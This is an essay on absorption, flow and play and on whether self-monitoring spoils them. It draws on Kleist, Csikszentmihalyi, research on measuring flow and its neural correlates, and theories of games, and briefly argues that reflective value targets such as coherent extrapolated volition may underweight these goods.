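# Absorption, flow and play as goods destroyed by self-monitoring

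## What absorption, flow and play have in common

Absorption, flow and play are states and activities in which people attend closely to what they are doing and very little to themselves. Examples include a climber on a hard pitch, a child building a dam and a listener absorbed in a record. People often name such moments among the best of their lives, but they have also long suspected that watching oneself spoils them. If so, this may matter to anyone who tries to learn what is good for people by having them reflect on their lives, because some goods might be present only while people are not reflecting.

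The best-known version of the suspicion comes from the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, in *Über das Marionettentheater* ("On the Marionette Theatre"), a dialogue that the newspaper *Berliner Abendblätter* printed in four parts in December 1810. The narrator tells a dancer about a graceful young man of about fifteen with whom he once went bathing. They had recently seen the statue in Paris of a boy pulling a thorn from his foot. As the young man set his own foot on a stool to dry it, he glanced into a large mirror, noticed the likeness and said so. The narrator had noticed it too, but he laughed and told his friend he was seeing ghosts. The young man blushed and raised his foot again to prove his point, but he couldn't repeat the pose. He tried perhaps ten times more, and looked so comical that the narrator could hardly keep from laughing. He began standing before the mirror for days on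 end, and within a year his charm had gone. The narrator offers this as a case of "what a mess consciousness had made of the natural grace of Man", in Peter Wortsman's translation, Kleist's *On the Theater of Marionettes* (2009).

The story is fiction, so it is evidence of little more than that readers find it believable. But even if it happened as told, the glance in the mirror did no harm. The young man saw himself in the middle of the movement, and the movement was still good enough to remind two people of a famous statue. The trouble began with the second attempt. By then his friend had laughed at him, he had someone to convince, and he was trying to look like a statue instead of drying his foot. Embarrassment, an audience, a new goal and attention to his own body could each have caused the trouble, and we can't tell from one anecdote which of them did. Psychologists have tried to separate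 these causes with experiments on skilled movement under pressure.

It is also unclear who lost what in Kleist's story. The young man's grace pleased the people who looked at him, but the narrator never mentions whether the young man himself enjoyed anything. The dancer's ideal performer is a puppet, which he says never strikes a pose because its operator controls only the centre of gravity and the limbs follow like pendulums. But a puppet feels nothing, and if grace can be greatest where there is no experience, it is different from whatever makes an absorbing afternoon good for the person who has it.

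The dancer in Kleist's "On the Marionette Theatre" says that grace grows as reflection weakens. At the end, which readers tend to forget, he adds that grace returns once knowledge has passed through infinity, so it is purest in the puppet and in the god. In his view, a moderate amount of self-knowledge does the damage. This is not enough to build a theory on, but it is a useful warning against inferring that a perfectly reflective being would have no use for absorption, flow or play just because a little self-consciousness spoils them.

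### Absorption, self-monitoring and reflective self-assessment

Absorption is attention so taken up by an activity or object that little is left for thoughts about oneself. Someone who misses her stop because she is reading a novel is absorbed. Psychologists also use the word for a trait. Auke Tellegen and Gilbert Atkinson gave the standard definition, which Hall, Schubert and Wilson (2016) quote in *The Role of Trait and State Absorption in the Enjoyment of Music* as "a disposition for having episodes of 'total' attention". *Absorption in Sport*, which develops a measure of the trait for athletes, also quotes them as saying that such episodes bring "an emphatically altered sense of self". Someone with the trait is easily absorbed in general but may still be bored on a particular evening.

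Hall and colleagues measured both absorption in the moment and the general trait. They asked students to choose one piece of music they found powerful and one they found boring, then answer questions after listening to each; 126 people completed the study. On a scale from 0 to 10 for "I love this piece", the powerful pieces averaged about 9 and the boring ones under 3. Absorption while listening, on a scale from 0 to 12, averaged 9.4 for the powerful pieces and 6.1 for the boring ones. Absorption in the moment was closely associated with liking the music, but the general trait was not. This only loosely fits the idea that absorption is part of what people enjoy. People may become absorbed because they already love the piece, and having everyone choose one powerful and one boring piece almost guarantees some correlation. Also, the two questions about absorption concerned distraction and concentration,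 so a listener could score high while thinking about her own feelings for the whole song.

Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's name for enjoyable, full involvement in a demanding activity, with reduced self-consciousness. The excerpt from his *Finding Flow* opens with a skier who is aware only of the snow, the trees and the position of her skis. He finds the same state in choirs, card games, surgery and good conversation. Play is harder to define, but a working definition is that players take up goals and rules largely for the sake of the activity these make possible. Csikszentmihalyi describes the player as living for a while in a self-contained universe, where she can act without asking what she should be doing or why.

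Absorption, flow and play overlap, but they are not the same. *The Flow Engine Framework*, a recent model of flow, lists absorption as a result of flow, but a person watching a thunderstorm from a porch can also be absorbed without doing anything demanding. A bored child losing at cards is playing but isn't absorbed. In the good cases of all three, people direct their attention outward, to the task, the music or the game, and do the thing at least partly for its own sake. Csikszentmihalyi calls such an activity or experience "autotelic". He concedes in *If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?* (1999) that motives are always mixed, and that a composer who loves the work also hopes to pay the bills with it.

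Self-monitoring means attending to one's own movements, performance or feelings while acting. A man telling a joke at dinner who starts listening to his own voice and wondering whether he is dragging the joke out is monitoring himself, and will probably tell it worse. Not all self-awareness is self-monitoring; a dancer can feel where her weight is without inspecting herself. In *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that people in flow keep a bodily sense of being the one who acts, and lose only the awareness of themselves as something to think about.

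Reflective self-assessment is a person's judgment, made from outside an activity, about how good the activity is or what kind of person she wants to be. For example, a woman might look through her calendar in late December and conclude that she works too much and sings too little. Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist who made flow famous, recommends something similar. He writes that many people have no idea which parts of their lives they enjoy, and he suggests keeping a diary or reflecting on the day in the evening to find out. He therefore sees no general conflict between experiencing flow and reflecting on it afterwards.

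### Aiming, watching and judging

A person can reflect on a good by aiming at it, watching it while it happens, or judging it before or afterwards. The second violinist in an amateur string quartet that meets one evening a month in the cellist's kitchen to play Haydn, for example, could do any of these.

The violinist aims at absorption when she chooses the programme. She wants to lose herself in the evening, so she picks pieces that all four players can manage and leaves her phone in the hall. Professionals plan this way too. The philosopher Simon Høffding followed the Danish String Quartet for several years and interviewed its players. Foultier's (2020) *Review of Simon Høffding, A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption* reports that the group's violist told him ten traditional Danish chorales would be a perfect occasion for intense absorption, because the players had grown up with that music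 and all pressure would be off. An aim like this guides the planning before the music starts. If the violinist keeps it in mind during the slow movement, and plays the notes in order to become absorbed, it may start to compete with the music for her attention. Kleist's young man had at least partly this trouble, since he failed once he had made the pose his goal.

A musician monitors herself when, partway through a slow movement, she checks whether she is enjoying herself or notices how stiff her right hand looks. Csikszentmihalyi thinks no one can do this and be in flow at the same time. He writes that people in flow are, strictly speaking, not happy at the time, because they are too involved to reflect on their state and being happy would interrupt them.

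Høffding's interviews make the matter less tidy. He had expected them to bear out Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who held that skilled action at its best is mindless, and he ended up a critic of that view. By Foultier's account he distinguishes five ways of being engaged with the music:

- In standard absorption, much the most common, the playing goes smoothly enough to leave room for reflection, imagination and noticing what is going on in the room.
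- Sometimes a player's mind wanders to the supermarket while the hands carry on.
- In frustrated playing, a pain, an accident or an inattentive audience breaks the engagement.
- In "ex-static" absorption the player seems to look down on the performance from a distance, without any stake in it.
- In "absorbed not-being-there", the rarest, normal perception falls away and the player may remember nothing afterwards.

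Only the last looks much like Dreyfus's mindless skill. Expert players often think while they play, and some feel they are observing the whole performance from above, without ruining it. Some of that thinking is surely about the next phrase, which is not self-monitoring. Even so, these interviews contradict the blanket claim that reflection destroys absorption. They may not apply to an amateur quartet playing at home. Høffding reserves the most intense forms of absorption for experts, but Foultier finds no good argument for this in Høffding's book and points to children so engrossed that they don't hear when someone calls them.

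People judge how good these activities are before or after doing them. A week before the quartet met, the violinist turned down a dinner invitation because she thought playing would be the better evening. On the bus home, she decides that it was the best two hours of her month. She can reach that verdict without having watched herself at any point, because she remembers the Haydn, is surprised at how late it is, and realises that she has not thought about work since seven o'clock.

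Judging her rehearsals afterwards can lead her to watch herself during them. If she writes up every rehearsal in a diary, she may find herself composing the entry during the minuet. But she could break this habit without giving up the diary.

### The argument

These distinctions make it possible to state an argument against one way of deciding what to do on people's behalf. A "value target" here is whatever designers set an AI system or institution to promote for people.

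1. Absorption, flow and play are good in themselves.
2. Self-monitoring damages them.
3. Designers build some value targets out of people's reflective self-assessments.
4. People who assess themselves in this way give these goods less weight than they deserve.

Therefore those targets give absorption, flow and play too little weight.

The main example of such a target is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". The proposal draws on people's considered views of their own desires and character, including which desires they would rather not have.

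The premise that these states are good in themselves means only that the absorption has some value, whatever else the episode brings. It does not mean that every absorbing episode is good overall, which would be hard to defend given Csikszentmihalyi's report that war veterans said their most intense flow came behind a machine gun.

The argument doesn't need the claim about self-monitoring, since its conclusion follows from the other three premises. The claim is there because it seems to support the last premise, but self-monitoring could spoil these goods without making people miss their value. To monitor is to attend to oneself during the activity, while to assess is to judge the activity from outside it. People can assess an activity afterward without having monitored themselves at the time, as the violinist on the bus did. One could therefore accept every experiment in which self-attention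 wrecks a performance and still think that people judge the value of absorption correctly.

Some evidence suggests that people notice the worth of absorption afterwards. On Csikszentmihalyi's account, people in flow are too busy to be happy, but once it is over they report having been in as positive a state as it is possible to feel. He also cites a survey that asked 6,469 Germans whether they ever get so deeply involved in something that nothing else seems to matter and they lose track of time. Twenty-three per cent answered "often" and 40 per cent "sometimes". People can evidently look back and recognise a state in which they were not keeping track of themselves. Neither finding settles how much weight they give that state when it competes with a promotion or a tidy house, which is what the last premise is about.

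People might undervalue the states that self-monitoring damages because they take in little about their own state while absorbed, and so have little to go on when they judge it later. Absorbed not-being-there is the extreme case, and one of the Danish players describes it as a kind of blackout. Yet Foultier reports that the musicians also describe it as a very powerful experience, so the gap in memory did not lead them to dismiss it. They are professionals who have built their lives around playing, though, and someone who lost an evening to a jigsaw puzzle might value the experience less.

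Another possible link is people's ideals. Someone may enjoy being carried away and still wish she were more deliberate and self-possessed. If a value target treats that wish as authoritative, the target could count against her absorption even though she remembers every absorbed hour fondly. This argument also needs no premise about self-monitoring, only one about what people admire.

Either way, "less weight than they deserve" presupposes some measure of what these goods deserve. If a good deserves exactly the weight a fully informed and reflective person would give it, then such a person cannot undervalue anything, and the last premise is false by definition when the assessor is ideal. Anyone defending the argument against CEV has to reject that measure or show that the procedure people actually build would fall short of the ideal.

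## Flow and the loss of self-consciousness

In the early 1970s many psychologists explained behaviour by external rewards and punishments. Csikszentmihalyi doubted that these could explain why some people work hard at climbing, chess or painting for its own sake. He asked hundreds of climbers, chess players, artists and others what their best moments felt like, and published the results in 1975 as *Beyond Boredom and Anxiety*. The interviewees described much the same experience whatever the activity, and the word "flow" came from their descriptions.

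He drew nine components of flow from these interviews, and researchers still use the list. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games* (Khoshnoud, Alvarez Igarzábal and Wittmann, 2020) treats three as conditions that help bring on flow and six as features of the experience.

A climber meets the conditions for flow when her route needs nearly all her skill (a balance of challenge and skill), she knows she is trying to reach the top without falling (clear goals), and she finds out at once whether a foothold will take her weight (immediate feedback). If she enters flow, she shifts her hips without first deciding to (merging of action and awareness). She thinks about the rock and forgets the quarrel she had at breakfast (concentration). She feels in control, although she could fall. She stops wondering how she looks to the people at the bottom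 (loss of self-consciousness). Forty minutes seem like ten (a changed sense of time). She would happily do it again tomorrow for the sake of the climbing itself (autotelic experience).

She would get bored on an easier route and frustrated on a much harder one. But matching challenge to skill doesn't guarantee flow, and may not always be necessary for it. Khoshnoud and colleagues cite a study in which people reported high flow even during undemanding activities, provided they thought it was important to succeed.

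The feedback condition also limits what "loss of self-consciousness" can mean. The climber in flow still has to notice that her left foot is slipping and that her forearms are tiring, so she can't have lost all attention to her own body and performance.

### Measuring flow without stopping it

Csikszentmihalyi and his colleagues studied flow in everyday life with experience sampling. They signalled people at random moments of the day and had them fill in a short form about what they were doing and how it felt. People report on the experience soon after having it, but responding to the signal interrupts their flow. A climber who answers a beeper halfway up has to stop climbing, and she has to think about herself to say whether she was self-conscious.

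Questionnaires given after an activity avoid interrupting it. The Flow State Scale, designed for sport, has 36 items, and the shorter Flow Short Scale suits many activities. But both rely on memory, and a single score for a whole afternoon can't show when flow came or how long it lasted.

Genc, Surer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Flow in Real Time*, tried to avoid both problems with a foot pedal. Forty people played *Thumper*, a rhythm game, in virtual reality for two 25-minute sessions. In one session they pressed the pedal harder the more they felt in flow, and in the other they just played. The researchers found no sign that using the pedal reduced flow scores on a questionnaire given afterwards, and the pedal readings correlated with those scores.

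This result is surprising if, as Csikszentmihalyi thinks, nobody can check on their own state and stay in flow, because the players were checking theirs for much of the 25 minutes. But 39 of the 40 had never played the game before and most rarely played any games, so they may have reached only mild flow, with some attention to spare. Pressing a pedal also takes less thought than answering a question in words. The experiment is good evidence that light self-observation can coexist with moderate involvement in a game, but much weaker evidence that a climber at her limit could observe herself and stay in flow.

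Researchers disagree sharply about how mild a state can be and still count as flow. Abuhamdeh (2020), in *Investigating the "Flow" Experience*, reviewed 42 psychological studies from the preceding five years and found 24 different ways of measuring flow. Most studies scored everyone's flow from low to high, but a few classified people as either in flow or not. Seventeen of the 42 left out enjoyment. Many averaged the conditions for flow with the experience itself, so having clear goals could raise a person's flow score. Csikszentmihalyi is partly to blame for this, because in 1975 he listed the conditions and the features together as elements of the flow experience, and he began to separate them consistently only about two decades later.

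How common flow appears to be depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In one popular method, they count any moment as flow if the person rates both the challenge and her own skill above her personal average. By that standard, a quarter or more of daily life often qualifies. In one study, researchers grouped people by their scores on a questionnaire filled in after exercise and concluded that 54 per cent had been in flow. Csikszentmihalyi, however, had described flow as a rare experience that people remember for years.

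Abuhamdeh proposes to reserve the word "flow" for a rare, highly enjoyable state that a person is either in or not in. To him, "low flow" makes no more sense than "mild rage". He suspects that researchers began treating flow as a matter of degree partly because rare states yield too few observations for statistical analysis. For lesser degrees of engagement, he recommends two older concepts, task involvement and intrinsic motivation. Task involvement is how much someone concentrates on an activity and becomes absorbed in it. Researchers usually measure intrinsic motivation by asking how interesting and enjoyable the activity is.

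He concedes that there is probably no sharp boundary in experience, and that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, as it is for high blood pressure. His case for following Csikszentmihalyi is largely that Csikszentmihalyi coined the term. This is a fair reason to use the word as Csikszentmihalyi did, but it doesn't show that Csikszentmihalyi's nine components belong together. The proposal would at least stop people from treating a result about moderately interested Tetris players as one about the best moments of a climber's life. Milder states, such as pleasant absorption in a jigsaw puzzle, may still be good even if they don't count as flow.

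Abuhamdeh notes that loss of self-consciousness and the merging of action and awareness were only weakly related to the other components of flow in earlier factor analyses, which identify questionnaire answers that rise and fall together. He suggests that people may notice these two features only when they are very deeply involved, which would be rare in the samples. This explanation would be consistent with the classic description of flow, but the relationships would also be weak if people in flow did not regularly lose self-consciousness. Few researchers have investigated the question. *Loss of Self-Consciousness*, a literature search covering 1975 to 2021, found 338 references, only 55 of which were on the subject.

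### What goes missing

A person who reports losing herself might have stopped thinking about how she appears to others, stopped feeling that she is the one acting, or stopped being aware of herself in any way. Most questionnaires were not designed to distinguish between these very different possibilities.

Thoughts about appearance are the easiest case. The climber was wondering what the people below made of her footwork, and then she wasn't.

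It is less likely that people in flow lose the sense of being the agent. Some do talk that way, such as a climber quoted by Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues who describes an almost "egoless" state in which the right move just happens. But a sense of control is also one of the nine features of flow, and a climber who felt that somebody else was moving her arms would be terrified. These people seem to have stopped deciding on each movement before making it.

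Philosophers disagree about whether any self-awareness remains in the deepest flow. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues hold that a bodily sense of self survives, but that flow temporarily removes two other kinds of self-awareness. One is picturing oneself at another time, as when someone imagines herself on the beach next summer. The other is thinking of oneself as someone with a history and a character, as when an addict wants to stop being one.

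*For-me-ness*, a 2026 paper on self-consciousness, challenges the claim that a bodily sense of self must remain during absorption. Someone who later says "I was completely absorbed" is using her concept of herself, and she can identify the episode as hers because her body did the acting. This doesn't show that she felt it to be hers at the time. The paper concedes that such reports can't refute the opposing view either. It is hard to see what report could, since a person who looks for the feeling while absorbed is no longer only absorbed, and afterwards she has to rely on memory.

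People in flow could still feel emotion even if they lost all self-awareness. The psychologist Martin Seligman has claimed that flow involves no emotion, because concentration uses up the resources needed for feeling. Abuhamdeh replies that people need self-awareness to recognise and label an emotion, but not to have it. Babies enjoy things months before they have a sense of self. He also argues that emotional reactions are largely automatic and take little attention, especially in skilled people. If he is right, Csikszentmihalyi's remark that people in flow are not happy at the time is misleading, because a climber can enjoy the whole climb without noticing that she is enjoying it.

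### Why attention leaves the self

Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues explain the loss of self-consciousness with active inference, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and then either revises the predictions or acts to make them come true. On this theory people choose among courses of action by a quantity called expected free energy. For a course of action u, it is roughly:

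G(u) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value)

The expected value rises as the likely results get closer to what the person prefers. People tend to choose the course of action with the lowest G, so they are drawn to actions that teach them something and to actions that get them what they want.

After years of training, a violinist knows what each movement of the bow will do, so she has little left to learn by trying things out and chooses her movements by their expected value. The same is true of someone picking up a coffee cup, but that is easy enough to do while planning lunch. The violin part is hard. She must correct a slightly misplaced finger at once, so she has to give nearly all her attention to what she hears and feels. The situation also changes too fast for her to plan far ahead, though she trusts that she will know what to do when the next moment comes. She therefore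 has no attention left for thoughts about herself, and no use for picturing herself in the future.

The theory also offers an explanation for why hard things feel easy in flow. It treats effort as the gap between what people would do out of habit and what the situation calls for. In a trained musician, the familiar setting triggers the right kind of concentration, so the gap is small.

Flow breaks down when its conditions are no longer met. If the violinist's note is slightly flat, she corrects it without thinking. But if she plays a plainly wrong note, she has to work out what to do next and starts thinking about herself, perhaps with some embarrassment. If the piece is too easy, her mind can wander.

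This story is plausible and explains why flow should need both skill and difficulty. But it is a theoretical model that the researchers built largely to fit reports people had already given, and at one point they protect it by stipulation. They discuss a ballet dancer who recalled thinking, mid-performance, that she was going to nail the coming balance. She kept dancing without a visible hitch, yet they count the thought as a break in flow. One could equally say that her flow survived a passing thought about herself, much as Høffding's quartet players stayed absorbed while they reflected. If every such thought ends flow by definition, no dancer could provide a counterexample.

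Farrokh, Davids and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an ecological dynamics theory of flow in sport*, reject the idea that the brain consults an internal model. They start from the psychologist James Gibson's idea of affordances, the things an environment offers a particular creature, for good or ill. For example, a steep snow slope offers a good run to a skilled skier, but a beginner could break a leg on it. On this view, the experience of skiing belongs to the relation between skier and slope, so we can't explain it by looking only inside the skier.

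They think the boundary of the self moves during flow, so they do not expect the self to be simply present or absent. A hockey player may experience the stick as part of herself during play, then later treat part of her own body as an object when she massages a bruise on her leg. They also point out that recent research gives only limited support to the loss of self-consciousness as a feature of flow, and that athletes who describe it draw on ideas about the self common in their culture. They would rather study how performers move. In a slackline experiment by Montull and colleagues (2020), for instance, measures of the walker's stability varied along with measures of flow.

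The caution about self-reports is sensible, but the moving boundary doesn't answer the question about embarrassment. A player can feel the stick as an extension of her arm and still be painfully aware of the crowd, because how far her felt body extends is separate from how much she thinks about the impression she is making. The theory is also young, and most of its case so far consists of predictions, such as that flow will come in irregular bursts and that averages across many people may be a poor guide to how it develops in any one person.

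### Automatic or attentive

Waterman (2022) concludes in *Zoned-In and Zoned-Out* that flow, which people often describe as automatic, needs both automatic skill and a mind engaged with the task, and that even the two together don't guarantee it. Waterman compares a baseball outfielder diving for a line drive with a commuter who drives home and realises he has missed his exit. Neither thinks about how to move his limbs, but the outfielder has studied the batter, chosen where to stand and sharpened his attention just before the pitch, while the commuter is thinking about dinner.

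Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued that skilled action is mindless, would have counted both men as absorbed. His model was fast chess, in which a player has five minutes for the whole game and almost no time to think. John McDowell disagreed, arguing that people use concepts even in unreflective action, though not always consciously. The philosopher Bergamin later proposed that expert performance consists of bursts of flow with gaps for reflection. But Waterman points out that the chess players in Csikszentmihalyi's original study also described flow, though they played slow chess, in which people think hard about most moves.

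Slow chess is also a problem for Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues' claim that flow rules out planning far ahead. A chess player may look six moves ahead and be wholly absorbed in doing so, presumably without thinking about herself. If so, people can lose self-consciousness while they reason at length, and the planning horizon may shrink only in fast activities such as surfing and playing the violin.

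Farrokh and colleagues have a further objection to calling flow automatic. A climber following a stored programme of movements wouldn't need to concentrate so hard, and the programme would be of little use on rock she had never touched. This objection leaves open whether attending to the mechanics of a practised movement disrupts it, which the experiments on choking address.

### Brains and heartbeats

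Brain imaging might offer a way to test whether people lose self-consciousness in flow without relying on self-reports. The default mode network is a set of brain regions that tend to be active when people think about themselves, remember or daydream. One of its main parts is the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. If people in flow forget themselves, these regions should be less active. The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich predicted more broadly that activity in the prefrontal cortex falls during flow as a more automatic system takes over, an idea called transient hypofrontality.

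The table lists the main studies of this kind. The first six come from the review by Khoshnoud and colleagues, and the study of guitarists comes from Barnett and Vasiu (2026), *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*.

| Participants | Task | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 men | Mental arithmetic, about 3 minutes at a time | MRI of blood flow | Less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala in flow |
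| 23 men | Mental arithmetic, 30 seconds at a time | Functional MRI | Much the same, with less activity in another default mode region |
| 20 people | Tetris and Pong, 3 minutes | Near-infrared light | Less medial and more lateral prefrontal activity |
| 31 men | Driving game, 3 minutes | Functional MRI | Higher flow scores with less default mode activity |
| 20 people | Tetris, 4 minutes | Near-infrared light | More activity in part of the prefrontal cortex |
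| 77 people | Tetris, 6 minutes | Near-infrared light | No link between frontal activity and flow |
| 32 jazz guitarists | Improvisation | EEG | Less frontal activity when flow was high |

The arithmetic experiments by Ulrich and colleagues are the most informative about the self. Participants did sums that were too easy, about right or too hard, and the medial prefrontal cortex was less active at the middle level than at either extreme. In the first experiment, the more flow a man reported, the larger the drop. If effort alone explained the drop, it would have been largest when the sums were hardest. Perhaps people who are failing start thinking about themselves again. This evidence is still indirect, because the medial prefrontal cortex is involved in more than self-reflection.

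Dietrich's broader prediction has less support. The largest Tetris study found no link, and two others found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex. That increase makes sense if flow requires concentration, which those parts help to sustain. Barnett and Vasiu reviewed nine studies and concluded that the default mode network becomes less active in flow while control regions become more active. They also argue that the two networks cooperate more closely. But one of the nine studies scanned people at rest and another had them think up creative ideas, so part of the case for cooperation comes from research on creativity rather than flow.

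A recent experiment shows how hard it is to tell absorption from mere busyness. In *Shielding the Mind With Flow*, Lingelbach, Vorreuther and colleagues (2025) had 13 people collect diamonds in a computer game while silently counting occasional target tones. Enemies appeared every 45 seconds in the easy version, every second in the overwhelming one, and at a rate adjusted to each player in the flow version. The researchers expected flow to shield players from the tones the most. Brain responses to the tones differed between the easy version and the other two, but neural engagement was similar in flow and overload, even though players performed and felt better in flow. A more sensitive pattern analysis distinguished all three versions, but this result needs repeating because the sample was so small. Ignoring the tones also wouldn't show that players had lost self-consciousness.

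Physiological measures conflict even more. When a computerised quiz matched people's ability, Keller and colleagues found less variation in the time between heartbeats, a common sign of mental effort, and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol. But among 22 men who ran a simulated air-supply system for an hour, greater flow was associated with moderate cortisol and more of the fast heartbeat variation that suggests less effort. In a driving simulation, 33 people reported less effort in flow than when the task was too hard, although their heart measurements indicated more. That last result, if it holds up, fits the idea that absorbed people notice little about their own state.

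A more serious problem is that many of these participants may never have been in flow. Farrokh and colleagues object that someone who comes to a laboratory for course credit and does an unfamiliar or highly constrained task is unlikely to reveal much about it. The table supports their objection, since students did sums for 30 seconds at a time or played Tetris for a few minutes at a difficulty someone else had set. Khoshnoud and colleagues add that some researchers labelled the medium difficulty "flow" without asking anyone how it felt. By Abuhamdeh's standard, most of this research is on task involvement rather than flow. The jazz guitarists are the best exception, since they had practised their task for years, and it is encouraging that their results are in the same direction as the arithmetic results.

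### Definition, cause or effect

Reduced self-consciousness has been part of Csikszentmihalyi's description of flow since 1975. If it is also part of the definition, a climber who spends the whole route worrying about her audience is not in flow, however well she climbs. The claim that self-consciousness spoils flow would then be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. To treat the claim as an empirical finding, researchers have to define flow by other features, such as deep and enjoyable involvement in a demanding task, and then measure how often self-consciousness is low during flow.

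Low self-monitoring in general is a poor definition, since flow requires some attention to one's own movements and performance. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues accept that dancers in flow can attend to the state of their bodies, as long as they don't start inspecting their bodies like objects. A climber who feels her foot slip is monitoring herself in a sense, but she does it in order to climb.

The evidence best supports the idea that self-forgetting is an effect of absorption. A demanding task takes up attention, leaving little for thoughts about oneself, and those thoughts stop. This fits the interviews and the arithmetic experiments, in which changing only the difficulty reduced activity in a brain region involved in self-reflection. It also explains why people can't bring the state about by trying to forget themselves and have to find something else to attend to.

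Csikszentmihalyi also believed that self-consciousness can prevent flow. *The consciousness state space (CSS)*, a 2014 paper on theories of the self, quotes him as calling "excessive self-consciousness" the main internal obstacle to flow, because it takes up attention that the activity needs. Consistent with this, Sheldon and colleagues (2015), whose studies Waterman describes, found that more mindful people, who observe each moment reflectively, reported less absorption, though not a weaker sense of control. But people who are easily absorbed may just be less inclined to observe themselves. To test whether self-consciousness reduces flow, an experimenter would have to make some people more self-conscious than others, keep the task equally difficult for everyone, and compare how much flow they report.

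The closest evidence in this literature comes from an experiment with weak electrical brain stimulation. Eleven trained gamers and 21 untrained ones reported more flow after real stimulation than after a sham version. The stimulation was meant to damp a region in the left prefrontal cortex and excite one further back on the right side of the brain. The result suggests that changing brain activity can change flow. However, the left prefrontal region supports many kinds of deliberate control, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of self-consciousness.

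Self-consciousness could well prevent flow, and flow could well remove self-consciousness. A climber who is nervous about the people below may struggle to settle into the route, but once the climbing absorbs her, she may have no attention left for nerves. Even so, losing self-consciousness could at most remove an obstacle to flow, since a commuter who absentmindedly misses his exit isn't watching himself drive but isn't in flow either.

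## Play and the goals players adopt for its sake

A climber at her limit has to care about reaching the top, or she would have no reason to attend so closely to the rock. Yet she may have no use for being at the top, and an easy path may lead up the back. People at play often care intensely, for an hour or two, about something they don't otherwise want. The main accounts of play differ over how people do this and how much they have to forget while doing it.

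### A world apart

In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the classic study of play, the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga describes play as a free activity outside ordinary life, with its own time, place and rules. Players gain nothing material from it and know it isn't serious, but it can absorb them completely.

For Huizinga, people can be absorbed in play while knowing they are playing. He describes a father who found his four-year-old son at the front of a row of chairs, playing trains. When the father hugged him, the boy asked him not to kiss the engine, because then the carriages wouldn't think it was real. The boy was absorbed in the game and was also trying to protect it.

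McDonald (2022), in an article also titled *Homo Ludens*, thinks the great contribution of Huizinga's book is its account of the "play spirit", the mood that animates play. Readers usually look to the book for a formal definition of play instead. McDonald's reading explains what is missing when people follow the rules of a game without any pleasure.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, in *Truth and Method* (1960), went further and gave the game priority over the player. In his view, play fulfils its purpose only if the player loses himself in it. He starts from back-and-forth movements that nobody steers, such as the play of light on water. In a tennis rally, each player must return whatever ball comes, and the rally takes a course that neither planned. Gadamer concludes that players are played by the game as much as they play it.

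This is a good description of how a rally can feel. But Gadamer wanted to explain how people experience works of art, and he wasn't reporting research on players. His description also leaves out that somebody decided to play and booked the court, and that either player can put down the racket and go home.

### Unnecessary obstacles

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave that decision a central place. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue, he set out to refute Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that games have no single thing in common. His short definition is that playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The full version has four parts, which Ridge (2019), in *Play and games*, applies to golf:

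- The golfer tries to bring about a state of affairs, namely the ball being in the hole. Suits calls this the "pre-lusory" goal (from the Latin for play), because one can describe it without mentioning the game.
- She uses only the means that the rules allow, which are mostly swings of a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- She accepts the rules because they make it possible to play golf. Suits calls this the "lusory attitude".

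The lusory attitude is the main difference between playing a game and following other rules that forbid more efficient means. A golfer accepts such rules for the sake of the activity they create, while a driver who keeps to a speed limit accepts it for the sake of safety or to avoid a fine.

Ridge thinks the definition lets in too much, since people who give testimony in court or debate in parliament also accept inefficient rules that make the activity possible. He also thinks it wrongly excludes cheats, since someone who used a marked deck all evening cheated at poker and so must have been playing it. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher who builds on Suits, adds that some storytelling games have no obstacles. He therefore treats the definition as a description of one important kind of game. This narrower reading is enough for the question of absorption, because it still shows how people can take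 on a goal for the sake of pursuing it.

Suits also distinguished play from playing a game. He defined play as temporarily using resources that mainly serve some practical purpose for activities done for their own sake. A boy who makes shapes in his mashed potato is playing in this sense, though he isn't playing a game.

### What "autotelic" means

Huizinga had already written that play has its aim in itself, and the usual word for this is "autotelic". But philosophers use the word in at least three ways. A man who sings in a choir might sing for intrinsic reasons, such as fun. He might value singing for itself, whatever comes of it. Or singing might be his end, so that if someone asked what he was singing for, he could name no further purpose. One of these can be true without the others. For example, he could value singing for itself and still turn up tonight only because the choir has offered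 to pay him.

Stephen Schmid argues that the word "autotelic" is too unclear to define play. He can't find any property that makes an activity an end in itself, and he points out that someone who plays for fun seems to have a further purpose, namely fun. He would rather define play by the player's intrinsic reasons.

Reimer (2024), in *Play as an Autotelic Activity*, defends the idea that play is its own end. To call an activity an end in itself, he argues, is to describe its role for the person doing it. Someone who bakes a cake only to serve it at a birthday party would gladly skip the baking if she could have the cake without it. Someone who bakes for the love of baking would not skip it, though she still wants a cake at the end. Each step is a means to the cake, but the baking as a whole is not a means to anything. In the same way, a basketball player can make every pass in order to win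 and still play the game for its own sake.

Reimer treats fun similarly. A person who takes a drug to feel euphoric would skip the drug if she could have the feeling without it. But nobody can have the fun of a basketball game without playing, since that fun is largely the pleasure of being absorbed in the game. Reimer borrows this idea from the philosopher Candace Vogler. It answers Schmid well when the pleasure is part of the activity, but less clearly when someone just wants a fun evening and would be as happy to go bowling.

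Ridge rejects the whole approach. He argues that an activity can be autotelic without being play, as when Gluteus Maximus, one of Suits's own characters, goes on contemplating the divine for its own sake while barbarians attack Rome. Suits was willing to call such contemplation play, but Ridge finds it far too serious. He also argues that puppies and very young children play without being able to think of anything as done for its own sake. This second objection is weaker, because a puppy can chase a ball for no further end without having any thoughts about ends.

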